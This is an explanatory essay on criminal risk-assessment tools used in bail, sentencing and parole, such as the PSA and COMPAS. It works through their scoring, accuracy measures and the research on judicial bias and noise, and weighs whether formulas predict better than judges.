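# Criminal risk-assessment tools: the case that they reduce judicial bias and inconsistency, and the claims that they are objective and valid

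## What the tools are and how courts use them

Criminal risk-assessment tools are fixed scoring rules that use facts about a defendant, such as age and past convictions, to estimate the risk of a future event, most often a missed court date or a new arrest. Courts and corrections agencies, especially in the United States, use them when deciding on bail, sentencing and parole. The companies and foundations behind the tools argue that judges working alone are inconsistent and sometimes biased, and that a score based on records of many earlier cases helps correct this. They describe the tools as objective, reliable and validated. The accuracy of that description depends a good deal on what goes into a score and how a court uses it.

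### Three decisions

The first decision these tools can inform is bail, when a judge decides whether to release a person before trial and on what conditions, such as a promise to return, regular check-ins, an electronic tag or a cash deposit. American jails book more than 10 million people a year, and most must appear in court within 24 to 36 hours, according to *Evidence to Move Forward* (Lovins and Magnuson, 2026), a study of a bail tool in Multnomah County, Oregon. Because nobody has yet proved the charge, the judge may legally consider only whether the person will come back to court and whether the public will be safe, according to *The Public Safety Assessment* by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), an initiative that helps courts adopt one of the tools. A pretrial score is meant to estimate both.

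At sentencing, the judge must also consider purposes such as punishment and deterrence, so risk is one of several considerations. In Michigan, the judge may see the score in the presentence report, a background document on the offender. The state's *COMPAS at PSI Manual* (2017) defines "evidence based sentencing" as using research to assess an offender's risk and needs and to recommend programmes that reduce reoffending. Under that definition, the score is meant to guide treatment and supervision, not the length of the sentence.

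Parole lets a prisoner serve the rest of a sentence outside prison, and a board usually decides whether to grant it. A risk score gives the board a forecast based on how people with similar records behaved after release.

### The main tools and their makers

The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, now called Arnold Ventures, developed the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in 2013 for bail decisions. Its researchers worked from about 750,000 cases in roughly 300 jurisdictions. The tool is free, its nine factors and their points are public, and Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah have adopted it statewide, according to APPR's undated page *About the Public Safety Assessment*. Staff fill it in from criminal and court records alone. APPR's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) forbids them to use anything the defendant says in an interview.

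COMPAS, a commercial product of equivant (formerly Northpointe), is a set of scales more than a single score. Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) lists forty-one scales, from which an agency picks the ones it needs. A pretrial office might use only the failure-to-appear scales, while a probation department might use the recidivism and violence scales to sort its caseload. The information comes from interviews, official records and questionnaires filled in by the person being assessed. The risk score uses only some of it. In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid wrote in the journal *Science Advances* that the model used 137 inputs. Equivant replied in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of these are "needs factors", which describe a person's problems for case planning and are not used to predict risk.

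The 2012 guide describes the violence score as a weighted sum of five inputs: current age, age at first arrest, history of violence, problems with work and education, and history of breaking the terms of supervision. The printed formula shows every weight only as the letter *w*, so a reader can see which inputs raise or lower the score but cannot compute it. The software then ranks the total against a comparison group that the agency has chosen and reports a decile from 1 to 10, where 1–4 usually means low risk, 5–7 medium and 8–10 high. A decile of 8 is a rank within that group, not an 80% chance of violence. Equivant now also offers a revision, COMPAS-R, which its undated product page, *Risk Needs Assessments*, advertises as "point-additive" and "transparent".

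The Level of Service/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI), written by Don Andrews, James Bonta and Stephen Wormith, grew out of Canadian correctional psychology. Multi-Health Systems (MHS) sells it, and its undated page *LS/CMI* lists 25 scoring forms at $150. An assessor interviews the person and scores 43 core items covering matters such as criminal history, work, family and substance use. Ten further sections deal with case management. The tool is used mostly in probation and prisons, where staff have time for an interview and want to know which problems to address as well as whom to supervise closely. MHS says in *Level of Service Suite* that 195 North American organisations use the LS/CMI or its predecessor, the LSI-R.

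Public bodies and universities have built tools too. The Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument has spread well beyond Virginia, and Multnomah County used a modified eight-item version until 2023. Three of the items required a jail interview, which limited how many people staff could assess before their first hearing. Lovins and Magnuson say the county changed to the PSA for this reason. The Ohio Risk Assessment System, which the University of Cincinnati manages, is a set of tools that includes one for pretrial use.

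*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of the research on judges and algorithms, found that most tools in use rest on older statistical methods. Calling them all artificial intelligence, as writers on the subject often do, is therefore misleading. The PSA's points appear to come from logistic regression, a standard technique for estimating how much each factor raises the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, with the results rounded to whole numbers. Outside attempts to reconstruct COMPAS suggest that it also roughly adds up weighted factors. So the dispute is mostly about short checklists whose arithmetic a person could do on paper. The review identified only one working example of advanced machine learning in the field, a system at Pennsylvania's parole board that combines the output of many decision trees.

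### A PSA score worked by hand

The PSA produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for failure to appear and one for new criminal arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for new violent arrest. For example, suppose a 22-year-old is arrested for a non-violent offence and already has a charge pending, one prior misdemeanour conviction and one missed court date in the past two years. The points for new criminal arrest come from the official fact sheet, APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), and Lovins and Magnuson give the same points in their 2026 study.

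| Factor | Points available | At age 22 | At age 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger at arrest | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Pending charge at arrest | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prior felony conviction | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Prior violent conviction | 1 (2 for three or more) | 0 | 0 |
| Missed court date in past two years | 1 (2 for two or more) | 1 | 1 |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | 2 | 0 | 0 |
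| **Total** | **13** | **7** | **5** |

A conversion table then sorts the totals into six groups. A total of 7 or 8 points falls in group 5, and 5 or 6 points in group 4, so this person drops from group 5 to group 4 after a birthday, even though the record is the same. The other two results use different weights. For failure to appear, the pending charge and the conviction add 1 point each and the recent missed court date adds 2. The total is 4 points, which falls in group 4 at either age. The violence total is 2, below the 4 points required for a flag. A violent current charge would have added 2 points and triggered the flag.

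The tool counts age at the *current* arrest, so a person's score for new criminal arrest can fall even after another missed hearing. Suppose the same person turns 23, misses a second hearing within the two years, and is arrested on the warrant with no new charge. Under the scoring manual, they lose the two age points and gain one for the second missed hearing. Their total for new criminal arrest drops from 7 to 6, which is group 4, although their failure-to-appear score rises from 4 to 5. COMPAS also uses age. Northpointe's guide describes a hypothetical 51-year-old man with five past arrests for violence or weapons, first arrested at 33, who is in decile 3 for violent risk. If he were 25 and first arrested at 16, he would be in decile 8. Crime becomes less common with age, so this is not a statistical mistake, but it means that a high score can reflect youth as much as conduct.

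The terms of use in APPR's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022) require courts to use automated scoring in real cases, to avoid human error, and prohibit any change to the factors or points.

### From score to recommendation

Local officials create a table, called a decision framework, that matches each combination of scores to a recommendation for the judge. APPR calls the current version a Release Conditions Matrix. In the *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* from the Superior Court of Calaveras County, California, the 22-year-old's scores (4 for failure to appear, 5 for new arrest) lead to Level 2, which means court date reminders, phone check-ins and any case-specific conditions. At 23, the same record leads to Level 1, which doesn't include the check-ins.

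Another county could fill in the same table differently, and places that use the same standard national tool treat its violence flag in very different ways. In a framework from the City of New Orleans, a flag moves the defendant up one level on a five-level risk scale. In one from the Arizona Courts, a flag triggers a recommendation of maximum conditions if the judge releases the person, whatever the other two scores are. Multnomah County calculates the flag but leaves it out of the report to the judge because other places had found it unreliable.

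The tool's sponsors have also changed their view of what the table should contain. Early PSA sites used a "Decision Making Framework" that matched scores and charges to a recommended decision. Arnold Ventures replaced it in 2018, and APPR's *Responsible Use of the PSA* now urges courts to drop any recommendation of detention or money bail, along with automatic increases for serious charges. Under this approach, the table applies only after a judge has decided to release someone. California's guidance for the Ohio pretrial tool similarly distinguishes the tool, which measures risk, from the matrix, which helps to manage it (California Courts, 2024).

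The judge still makes the final decision. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* lists other factors to consider, including the severity of the charge, what the lawyers and victims say, and the person's job, family and housing. The Montana Courts' *Montana Pretrial Release Guide* tells judges to set conditions consistent with the matrix but gives them discretion to deviate. A decision that departs from the recommendation is called an override. Northpointe, which makes one of the tools, told corrections staff in its guide to expect to disagree with the computed risk in about 10% of cases. Judges do depart from the recommendations, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the scores have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

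### The terms for judging a score

If 20 of 100 released defendants have a new arrest before trial, the *base rate* is 20%. (In Multnomah County it was about 17%, weighting each group's rate by its size.) Suppose a tool classes 36 of the 100 as high risk, and 12 of those 36 have a new arrest while 24 do not. The *false positive rate* is the share of people without a new arrest whom the tool classed as high risk, which is 24 of 80, or 30%. This is easy to confuse with the share of the high-risk group who had no new arrest, which is 24 of 36, or 67%. An advocate can cite either figure for the same tool.

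The share of people classified correctly is a poor guide here. The imaginary tool classifies 68 people correctly: 12 who were labeled high risk and had a new arrest, and 56 for whom neither was true. A rule that labeled nobody high risk would classify 80 people correctly. The result also depends on the threshold for "high" risk. A lower threshold correctly labels more of the people who will have a new arrest, but wrongly labels more of those who will not. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi rightly treat the choice of threshold as a question of values that statistics cannot settle.

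*AUC*, short for area under the curve, does not require a cutoff score. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who had the event scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting as half. If two people with new arrests scored 5 and 3, and three people without scored 4, 3 and 1, there are six possible pairs of one person from each group. The person with the arrest scored higher in four pairs and tied in one, so the AUC is 4.5 out of 6, or 0.75. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

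AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people by risk, so it cannot show whether the predicted percentages are right. A tool has good *calibration* if about 10 in every 100 people it gives a 10% risk go on to have the event. Calaveras County's matrix gives people in group 5 a 55% chance of staying arrest-free, which implies that 45% will have a new arrest. In Multnomah County, 30.1% of group 5 had a new arrest. The rate there rose with every step up the scale, so the ranking held, but a Multnomah judge who relied on the Calaveras percentage would overstate the risk by about half. Courts do use percentages from other places. Tuolumne County (2024), also in California, states that its matrix takes its success rates from the places where researchers developed and validated the PSA.

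Part of the gap between 45% and 30% may come from what each place counts, since Multnomah's study included only new jail bookings, while the PSA's own definition also includes arrests by citation or summons. Under either definition, the tools predict *rearrest*, which stands in for crime because nobody has a record of all the crimes people commit. A released defendant who commits an undetected burglary therefore counts as a success, and one whom the police arrest by mistake counts as a failure. Similarly, the PSA counts a missed court date only if the court responded, for instance with a warrant, so a patient judge will have fewer recorded failures to appear than a strict one. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) called the second outcome "new criminal activity", while APPR's current page, *How the PSA Works*, more precisely calls it "new criminal arrest".

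## The argument that judges need correcting

The case for giving judges a score starts from what judges do without one. Its proponents seldom set out the whole argument, but their papers and web pages rely on four claims:

1. Judges working alone are biased and inconsistent.
2. A formula predicts missed court dates and new arrests better than judges do.
3. The formula's score is objective and valid.
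4. Judges who see the score will make better decisions.

Each claim can fail separately. Judges could be erratic and still predict better than a checklist, because they hear things in the courtroom that the checklist leaves out. A formula could beat the average judge and still depend on skewed arrest records. An accurate score changes nothing if judges ignore it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi similarly argue that studies of how well a tool predicts, whether it beats judges, and what judges do with it answer different questions, and that answering one does not settle the others. Showing only that judges err therefore establishes rather little about the tools.

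### The case in the proponents' words

*Continuing the Conversation On Bias*, an undated post on equivant's website, contains a short version of the argument. The company writes that when one person takes in the information, analyses it and decides, "there's an inherent risk of bias and inconsistency". It attributes this risk to human nature, not ill will, and lists things that can sway a decision, including how the day is going, past experience and "even whether we've eaten lunch yet". It names no study, though the lunch remark almost certainly comes from a famous study of Israeli parole judges.

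The post also cites the criminologist Tim Brennan, who points out that people learn by seeing the results of what they did, and that judges often never find out what happened to the people they released. This is a better argument than the one about lunch because it doesn't depend on an unusual psychological effect. It also applies in part to the tools, since the records used to build them can't show what detained people would have done if released. equivant says COMPAS supplies "an unbiased analysis of the information" while people still gather the facts and make the decision. The company argues from the weaknesses of judges to the soundness of its product without comparing the two.

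Northpointe had made a longer case to sentencing judges a few years earlier in a company white paper, *Connecting the Dots* (Brennan and Ilarraza, 2015). The paper begins with the harm that mass imprisonment does and traces the growth of American prisons mainly to harsher sentencing, including mandatory minimums and "three strikes" laws. Legislators made those choices, and no risk score can undo them, so this part of the paper supports shorter sentences more than it supports scoring.

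Brennan and Ilarraza write that dozens of studies have "unequivocally" shown statistical risk assessment to be superior to expert judgment, and that it generally misclassifies fewer people as high risk. The works they cite for this date from 1987 to 2000. Whether statistical assessment produces fewer false positives also depends on the cutoff for "high" risk. Michigan's manual ties the score to treatment and supervision, but Brennan and Ilarraza say it should also inform the length of a sentence, and they recommend more incarceration for high-risk offenders.

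The white paper quotes Anne Milgram in its margin. Milgram, a former attorney general of New Jersey, led the Arnold foundation's criminal justice work when it developed the PSA. In her view, better technology serves "something that government officials are sworn to uphold: justice". By 2019 the foundation's case was more guarded. In April, Arnold Ventures' *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI's Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019) presented validated assessments as an approach that "aims to reduce racial bias in our courtrooms". Two months later, in *Risk Assessments, When Paired with Appropriate Policies, Can Contribute Significantly* (2019), the foundation conceded that over-policing of communities of color had led to "skewed criminal justice data", but still called the tools "an objective way to analyze relevant data".

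Those two statements are hard to reconcile, because a rule that treats every record alike will pass on any flaws in them. The foundation dealt with this by widening its claim. It wrote that risk assessment "by itself is not the answer", but that it can help when a court pairs it with policies meant to release more people and reduce racial disparities. This position is more defensible, but it makes the tool's contribution harder to identify. If a county adopts the PSA and a more lenient release policy together, and its jail population falls, the policy may account for most of the drop.

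### A former supporter changes its mind

The Pretrial Justice Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for bail reform, was an important supporter of these tools until 2020. That year, its report *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) described them as "a veneer of scientific objectivity" over "very weak guesses about the future".

The institute's main reason was race. Arrest and conviction records reflect whom the police stop and what prosecutors charge, so a tool built on them inherits those patterns. The institute reviewed common factors one by one. For pending charges, it cited a study of 10,753 cases in San Francisco, which took an average of 90 days for Black defendants and 77.5 for white defendants. Someone whose case stays open longer is more likely to have a charge pending at a new arrest, whatever the reason for the delay. A pending charge also carries the most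 weight in the PSA's score for new criminal arrest.

The other reasons concern prediction. The original purpose of bail was to stop people from fleeing, but the tools predict any missed court date, including one missed for lack of childcare or a bus. Real flight is rare. According to the institute, 3% of people released on felony charges never appear and are still missing a year later. It reported an AUC of 0.644 for the PSA's failure-to-appear score and noted that many disciplines regard anything below 0.7 as poor. It added that more than nine in ten people with the PSA's violence flag are not arrested for violence before trial. Even so, 73% of counties with a pretrial tool reported in the institute's 2019 survey that they used it to decide whether to release or detain.

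Some of this evidence is weaker than it appears. An AUC of 0.644 is modest, but it is a reason to prefer unaided judges only if they do better, and the institute compared the figure with a general standard, not with judges. The violence figure partly reflects how rare arrests for violent crime are. By the institute's account, about 1% of people released in Washington, DC, have a new arrest for a violent crime. A flag that picked out people with eight times that risk would be informative, but 92% of them would still have no such arrest. That is a good argument against jailing people because of a flag, but it does not show that the flag is worthless. The objection about biased records is harder to answer, and Arnold Ventures had already conceded its premise. Still, none of these objections is an argument for judges working alone.

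### Bias and noise

Proponents tend to mention bias and inconsistency together, as equivant does, but they are different faults and a formula affects them differently. Bias is a lean in one direction. Inconsistency, or *noise*, is scatter. When judges estimate a risk, both contribute to the total error:

mean squared error = bias² + noise variance

The mean squared error is the average of the squared gaps between the estimates and the true value. Bias is the average gap, and the noise variance measures how widely the gaps spread around that average.

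Suppose the true risk for a certain type of defendant is 20%. One judge always estimates 30%, which gives a bias of 10 points, no noise and a mean squared error of 100. A second judge estimates 10% half the time and 30% the other half. This judge has no bias, but the variance from noise is 100, so the mean squared error is the same. A third judge alternates between 20% and 40%, which combines the first judge's bias with the second's noise and gives a mean squared error of 200.

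A formula gives the same answer whenever it receives the same facts, so its noise is zero, but it can still be biased. A formula that put all these defendants at 35% would be consistent, yet its error would be 225, worse than that of any of the three judges. A tool therefore removes noise from the estimate almost by definition, but whether it also reduces bias depends on the data and on how its makers built it.

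Racial bias is a difference between groups, so measuring it also requires calculating a judge's error for each group separately. A judge who overestimated the risk of Black defendants by 10 points and underestimated that of white defendants by 10 would have an average error of zero if the two groups were the same size, despite being biased.

### The same file, fifty judges

The most direct way to measure noise is to give many judges the same case. In 1974 Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge of the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, did this with 50 federal judges in the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont. The judges read identical presentence reports on 20 defendants and chose a sentence for each. In an extortion case, the sentences ranged from three years in prison and no fine to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. In 16 of the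 20 cases, the judges disagreed on whether the defendant should go to prison at all.

Because the files were identical, the differences can only have come from the judges. However, the judges worked from paper files, with no defendant in front of them, and before federal sentencing guidelines existed. The study is also about punishment, and there is no correct sentence to compare theirs with. It is very good evidence that judges are inconsistent with one another, but it provides little evidence about how well they predict.

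Bias is harder to measure. Judges in New York City release a larger share of white defendants than of Black defendants before trial, but this could reflect a difference in risk. That can't be checked directly, because nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (2022), David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Peter Hull used the fact that the city's courts assign bail judges more or less at random, so each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. The most lenient judges release nearly everyone, so their results give a good idea of how often each racial group would miss court or be arrested again if everybody went free. When the economists used these estimates to compare white and Black defendants with the same underlying risk, about two thirds of the gap in release rates remained.

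This is much better evidence of bias than a simple comparison of release rates, but it still relies on recorded misconduct, which depends partly on policing. The two thirds also includes both prejudice and the use of race to guess risk, and the economists found signs of both. Either way, the first claim in the proponents' argument has solid support in at least one large city.

### The lunch study

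*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) covers 1,112 rulings that eight Israeli judges made over 50 days. The judges sat on two parole boards that handled about 40% of the country's parole requests, and they had more than 22 years' experience on average. They heard between 14 and 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, and two meal breaks divided the day into three sessions. The share of requests they granted fell from about 65% at the start of a session to close to zero by the end, then returned to about 65% after the break.

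All eight judges were more favourable at the start of a session than at the end. The pattern persisted when the researchers controlled for the gravity of the crime, the time served, earlier prison terms and access to a rehabilitation programme. They suggested that repeated decisions tire judges, who then choose the easier option of leaving the prisoner in prison. They acknowledged being unable to test the effect of food directly. The refusals were also less final than they sound in most retellings, since 48.4% were postponements or came with a later review, on average about a month away.

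The researchers found that whether a prisoner was Jewish or Arab had no significant effect on the decisions of the judges, who were all Jewish. If the study is right, the judges were very inconsistent but showed no sign of ethnic bias.

The decline in success rates over each session may reflect the order of the cases. If the stronger cases came first, even a perfectly alert judge would grant more requests early. Chatziathanasiou (2022) recounts in *Beware the Lure of Narratives* that Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard investigated this in 2011. They interviewed people involved in the hearings and learned that the boards tried to finish one prison's cases before a break and usually heard prisoners without a lawyer last. These prisoners made up about a third of the cases and succeeded 15% of the time, against 35% for prisoners with a lawyer. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern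 survived when they controlled for legal representation, but they did not report whether it became weaker. On these figures, legal representation cannot explain the whole decline. Even if every early case had a lawyer and every late case had none, the success rate would fall from 35% to 15%, not from 65% to nearly zero.

Time management might explain more. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, simulated a judge who never tires or errs, hears cases in random order and postpones any that seem likely to run into the break. With five minutes left, 12% of favourable cases would still fit, compared with 46% of unfavourable ones. Since 36% of all cases are favourable, only about 13% of the cases short enough to start would end in the prisoner's favour. The postponed case then opens the next session,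 which raises the success rate just after the break. The simulation produces a curve much like the real one without any effect of hunger or fatigue.

Glöckner acknowledges that the simulation assumes someone can guess how long the next case will take, perhaps from the thickness of the file, but Danziger and colleagues maintain that the judges knew nothing about the next case in advance. Without that foresight, the simulated drop was only about 15%, and it depended on the original researchers' decision to leave out the last 5% of cases.

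The size of the effect is itself a problem. Glöckner puts it at 1.96 on a standard scale where 0.8 counts as large. When 23 laboratories tried to reproduce mental depletion, the mechanism Danziger and colleagues had in mind, the average effect was 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. In *Impossibly hungry judges*, Lakens (2017) rejects the finding on these grounds alone, arguing that if hunger affected people this strongly, "our society would fall into minor chaos every day at 11:45".

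Two of the original three researchers and their colleagues examined newly collected Israeli parole decisions from 2005 to 2008 in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025). They found "a similar, though weaker, pattern", and conclude from several tests that neither lawyers nor time management is the main cause. They also treated the order of cases as random to estimate how parole affects the chance of returning to prison. Prisoners who got parole because their cases were heard early were less likely to return. A rise of 1 percentage point in the chance of parole lowered the chance of return by 0.6 points. If the order really was arbitrary, the refusals at the end of a session also did harm by making prisoners more likely to return to prison.

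So the original drop from 65% to nearly zero is too large to take at face value, but Chatziathanasiou probably went too far in 2022 when he concluded that there is no effect at all. His complaint about how people use the study is more persuasive. He found the study cited throughout the writing on algorithms in law, usually in reply to worries about biased software, and he argues that almost any reform looks urgent next to a judge who jails people because he is hungry. Even if every number in the study is correct, it is a poor argument for risk scores, because a score would be the same before and after lunch but the judge reading it would be just as tired. Meier and colleagues suggest the simpler remedy of making judges take breaks.

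### Judges as formulas

The contrast between erratic judges and consistent formulas may be overstated. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines whether judges already follow simple rules of their own, using 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. In each case the magistrate chose between a personal bond, which releases the defendant without payment, and a secured bond, which requires payment first. The magistrates granted personal bonds in 17.5% of cases.

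The researchers searched for small decision trees that reproduced each magistrate's past decisions. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, for instance about age, earlier warrants and pending cases. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, a tree no more than five questions deep matched at least 85% of the decisions, and age mattered for all 21.

The 85% figure is inflated because the researchers first removed the cases that none of a magistrate's best trees could predict, about 18% of the total. Also, guessing "no personal bond" every time would be right in 82.5% of cases in the full set, so high overall accuracy alone is weak evidence that the trees work. The researchers guarded against this second problem by checking that the trees did well on both kinds of decision, but the first problem remains. The results suggest that most of these magistrates are fairly predictable most of the time.

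The researchers read the paperwork for 100 of the removed cases and could explain every one by an error on the form, a record from another county, or something that came up at the hearing. Two family assault cases looked alike in the court's data, with charges of the same class of misdemeanour. One man had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle, and the magistrate granted a personal bond. The other had repeatedly punched his wife and hit their three-month-old child, and the magistrate refused one. Apparent noise in the data can be a judge responding to facts that the data lack, and a tool that uses only court records would lack them too.

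The magistrates' rules also differed from one another. When Manchanda and colleagues matched similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same result 76% of the time, while two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. The researchers call the second figure close to random guessing, but two decisions picked at random from the whole set would agree about 71% of the time, because 82.5% of decisions went one way. Agreement as low as 55% suggests that some magistrates grant far more personal bonds than others, or it may partly reflect how the researchers sampled the pairs. The gap between 76% and 55% is more informative than either number alone, and it suggests that the outcome depends heavily on which magistrate is on duty.

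There is also a hint of bias. For 12 of the 21 magistrates, whether the defendant was Black was among the 15 most useful predictors of their decisions. This does not prove that those magistrates took race into account, since race may be correlated with something missing from the data, but it is a good reason to examine their decisions more closely.

### Error or disagreement

Variation between judges counts against them only if it is error, and some of it may be disagreement about values. Suppose two judges both think a defendant has a 20% chance of a new arrest. One detains anyone above 15% and the other releases anyone below 30%, so they treat this defendant in opposite ways even though they made the same prediction. Mean squared error doesn't apply here because it is calculated against a true value, and there is no true value for how much risk a community should accept to keep an unconvicted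 person out of jail.

Manchanda and colleagues interpret some of their results as a sign that judges have "quite different values when making pretrial decisions". The treatment of young defendants may be an example. The trees for two magistrates gave opposite answers in 94% of cases where the defendant was 24 or younger. One magistrate may treat youth as a sign of risk, as the PSA does, while the other may see it as a reason for a second chance. Data on new arrests could show which of them predicts better, but the Harris County records had none. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues have made a roughly similar comparison between New York judges and a formula. Even perfect data could not show how much allowance a court should make for youth.

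A defendant who draws a stricter judge is unlucky whatever the reason judges differ, and a legal system has good reason to reduce that bad luck. But the remedy depends on the reason. Better predictions could help judges who misjudge risk. If judges agree about the risk and differ over how much of it to tolerate, they learn nothing new from a score and will go on disagreeing. Someone has to choose a single threshold for all of them to make them consistent. A county does something like this when it adopts a decision framework, and it could also do it with written bail guidelines and no risk score.

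## Whether formulas predict better than judges

The belief that formulas predict better than experts is older than any of the tools now used in court. The American psychologist Paul Meehl argued for it in a 1954 book about how clinicians forecast behaviour. He pointed out that clinicians can combine interview notes and test results only by judgment or by a fixed rule, such as an equation or a table. He reviewed 20 studies that had tried both. In all but one, the fixed rule did about as well as the clinician or better, according to Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues (2021), in *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending Better than Unstructured Judgment?* Some of the results were therefore ties, which favour a formula where it is cheaper but don't show that it predicts better.

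Later reviews pooled many more studies. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies and found statistical predictions about 10% more accurate than clinical ones. A 2006 review of 67 studies by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues found an advantage of 13% overall and 17% for violence and crime. These figures appear in Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal?*, an undated page for forensic psychologists.

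These reviews are less relevant to courts than their frequent citation suggests. Grove and colleagues included vocational assessments and "diagnoses of homosexuality". Each review contained ten or fewer studies of offending, and the formulas in those studies were research models that nobody used in practice. Clinicians did worst against formulas when they had only an interview to go on, and the gap was smaller when they knew the base rate.

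### How bad were the clinicians?

Early research suggested that experts were poor at predicting violence. In 1981 the psychologist John Monahan estimated, from the five studies then available, that clinicians who predicted violence were right at most a third of the time. The American Psychiatric Association told the US Supreme Court in *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983) that psychiatrists should not testify about a defendant's long-term dangerousness, but the Court disagreed and continued to allow such testimony.

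Monahan's figure, like the one for the PSA's violence flag, is weaker evidence of poor prediction than it seems. Violence is uncommon, so a clinician whose predictions of violence are right a third of the time may still do far better than chance. Douglas Mossman reanalysed the early studies in 1994 using AUC and found that clinicians could tell violent from nonviolent patients with modest accuracy, though the formulas still did better.

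Viljoen and colleagues reexamined the evidence in 2021 because so much practice relied on it. They expected the tools to be more accurate, and Viljoen has written a risk tool for adolescents, so they had no obvious reason to be harsh on them. They found nine systematic reviews, which drew on 46 studies of unaided judgment covering 11,174 people. Thirty of the 46 studies dated from the 1980s or earlier, and 41 had a high risk of bias. Only 12 tested a risk tool and unaided judgment on the same people. Another 25 included no formula, so reviewers had to compare their results with those of formulas tested elsewhere, perhaps on different kinds of patients or over a longer follow-up.

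Several of the flaws favoured the formulas. In nine of the ten studies that the team assessed for this problem, researchers had tested a statistical model without checking it on a fresh sample. In Mossman's reanalysis, models had an average AUC of 0.89 when tested on the data that produced them, but only 0.71 on new data. The clinicians were also usually making real decisions, while researchers calculated the formula's scores only for the study. A hospital that believes a patient is dangerous will watch that patient closely, and if the supervision prevents violence, researchers will count the clinician's correct warning as an error.

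Perhaps the most serious problem is that 19 of the 46 studies used legal decisions in place of forecasts. If a board released someone, the researchers assumed it considered the person low risk. But boards and judges release people for other reasons too, such as jail crowding.

Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025) then carried out the study they had said was missing. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments?* pooled 31 studies that compared a tool directly with unaided judgment, with 169 effect sizes from 45,673 judgments of risk. The tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than unaided judgment. The result held when the team allowed for risk of bias, and across different populations, settings and ways of measuring the outcome.

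This supports the formulas much better than Meehl or Grove does. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, though it could still be small, and in 2011 the American Psychological Association had told the Supreme Court that structured tools offered "a modest advantage". The older research also provides little evidence about judges. Only 18 of the 46 studies in the 2021 review took their samples from prisons, forensic hospitals or other justice settings. Most of the rest concerned psychiatric patients or men in treatment for sexual offences, and the people judging them were mostly clinicians, who often have far longer with a patient than a judge has with a defendant at a bail hearing.

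### Untrained people against COMPAS

Dressel and Farid's 2018 article in *Science Advances* seemed to show that predicting reoffending doesn't require expertise. They recruited people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks, and asked each to predict from short descriptions whether 50 real defendants would reoffend. As a group, the participants were about as accurate as COMPAS.

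equivant replied that "virtually equal predictive accuracy" was not a criticism at all, and that the finding "confirms the valid performance" of COMPAS. This confuses two questions. COMPAS may well predict better than chance, and a tie with human forecasters doesn't refute that. But a court adopts a tool in order to do better than people would do without it. If strangers on the internet can match the tool from a few lines of text, a tie is a reason not to buy it.

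The company argued more convincingly in the same passage that pooling many people's guesses is a known way to improve a forecast. Individual errors partly cancel when they are averaged, whereas a defendant appears before a single judge. The company also objected to Dressel and Farid's two-question scale, which performed about as well as COMPAS. It suspected *overfitting*, which happens when a model learns accidental features of its own data and so looks more accurate than it is. That is a real danger for a model with dozens of inputs, but much less so for one with two inputs and a large sample. equivant's reply also states that the COMPAS risk score has only six inputs, which makes it less surprising that a model with two could perform about as well.

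Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues gave a more convincing answer in 2020. Dressel and Farid had told participants after every guess whether they were right, so participants could learn as they went. Judges rarely get such feedback, and Lin told the magazine Yale Scientific that it may take two years to arrive. When Lin's team withheld feedback, the algorithm did substantially better than the participants.

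The gap was widest for violent crime. Participants consistently overestimated how many defendants would commit it, and only those who received feedback lowered their predictions. This suggests that the feedback partly worked by teaching them the base rate, which fits the earlier finding that clinicians came closer to the formulas when they knew the base rate. A court might therefore get some of the benefit of a risk tool by telling its judges how often released defendants are arrested again, though neither experiment tested this on judges.

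The original result is still cited despite Lin's. *Psychological AI* (2023), an article on designing algorithms around human psychology, still says that COMPAS cannot predict better than "poorly paid workers" on Amazon's site, and still says it uses more than 130 variables. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think the workers probably did well because of the feedback. They add that such experiments also make people look better at predicting because participants see only a few relevant facts, in the same format each time, while a judge has to pick those facts out of police reports, victims' statements and lawyers' arguments.

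### Why judges are hard to test

A researcher needs both forecasts and outcomes to grade a forecaster, and court records lack some of each. Judges record a decision rather than an estimate, such as a 30% chance that a defendant will miss court, and the decision may reflect goals other than risk. A judge who sends a low-risk offender to prison for a serious crime may have judged the risk correctly and meant the sentence as punishment. Economists call this the *omitted payoff* problem. It is smaller at bail hearings, where the law limits what the judge may consider, but a judge might still hesitate to jail someone who would lose a job.

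Data on outcomes are incomplete because the records show how defendants behaved only if they were released, a problem known as *selective labels*. If a formula would have released people whom a judge detained, the records cannot show which decision was right.

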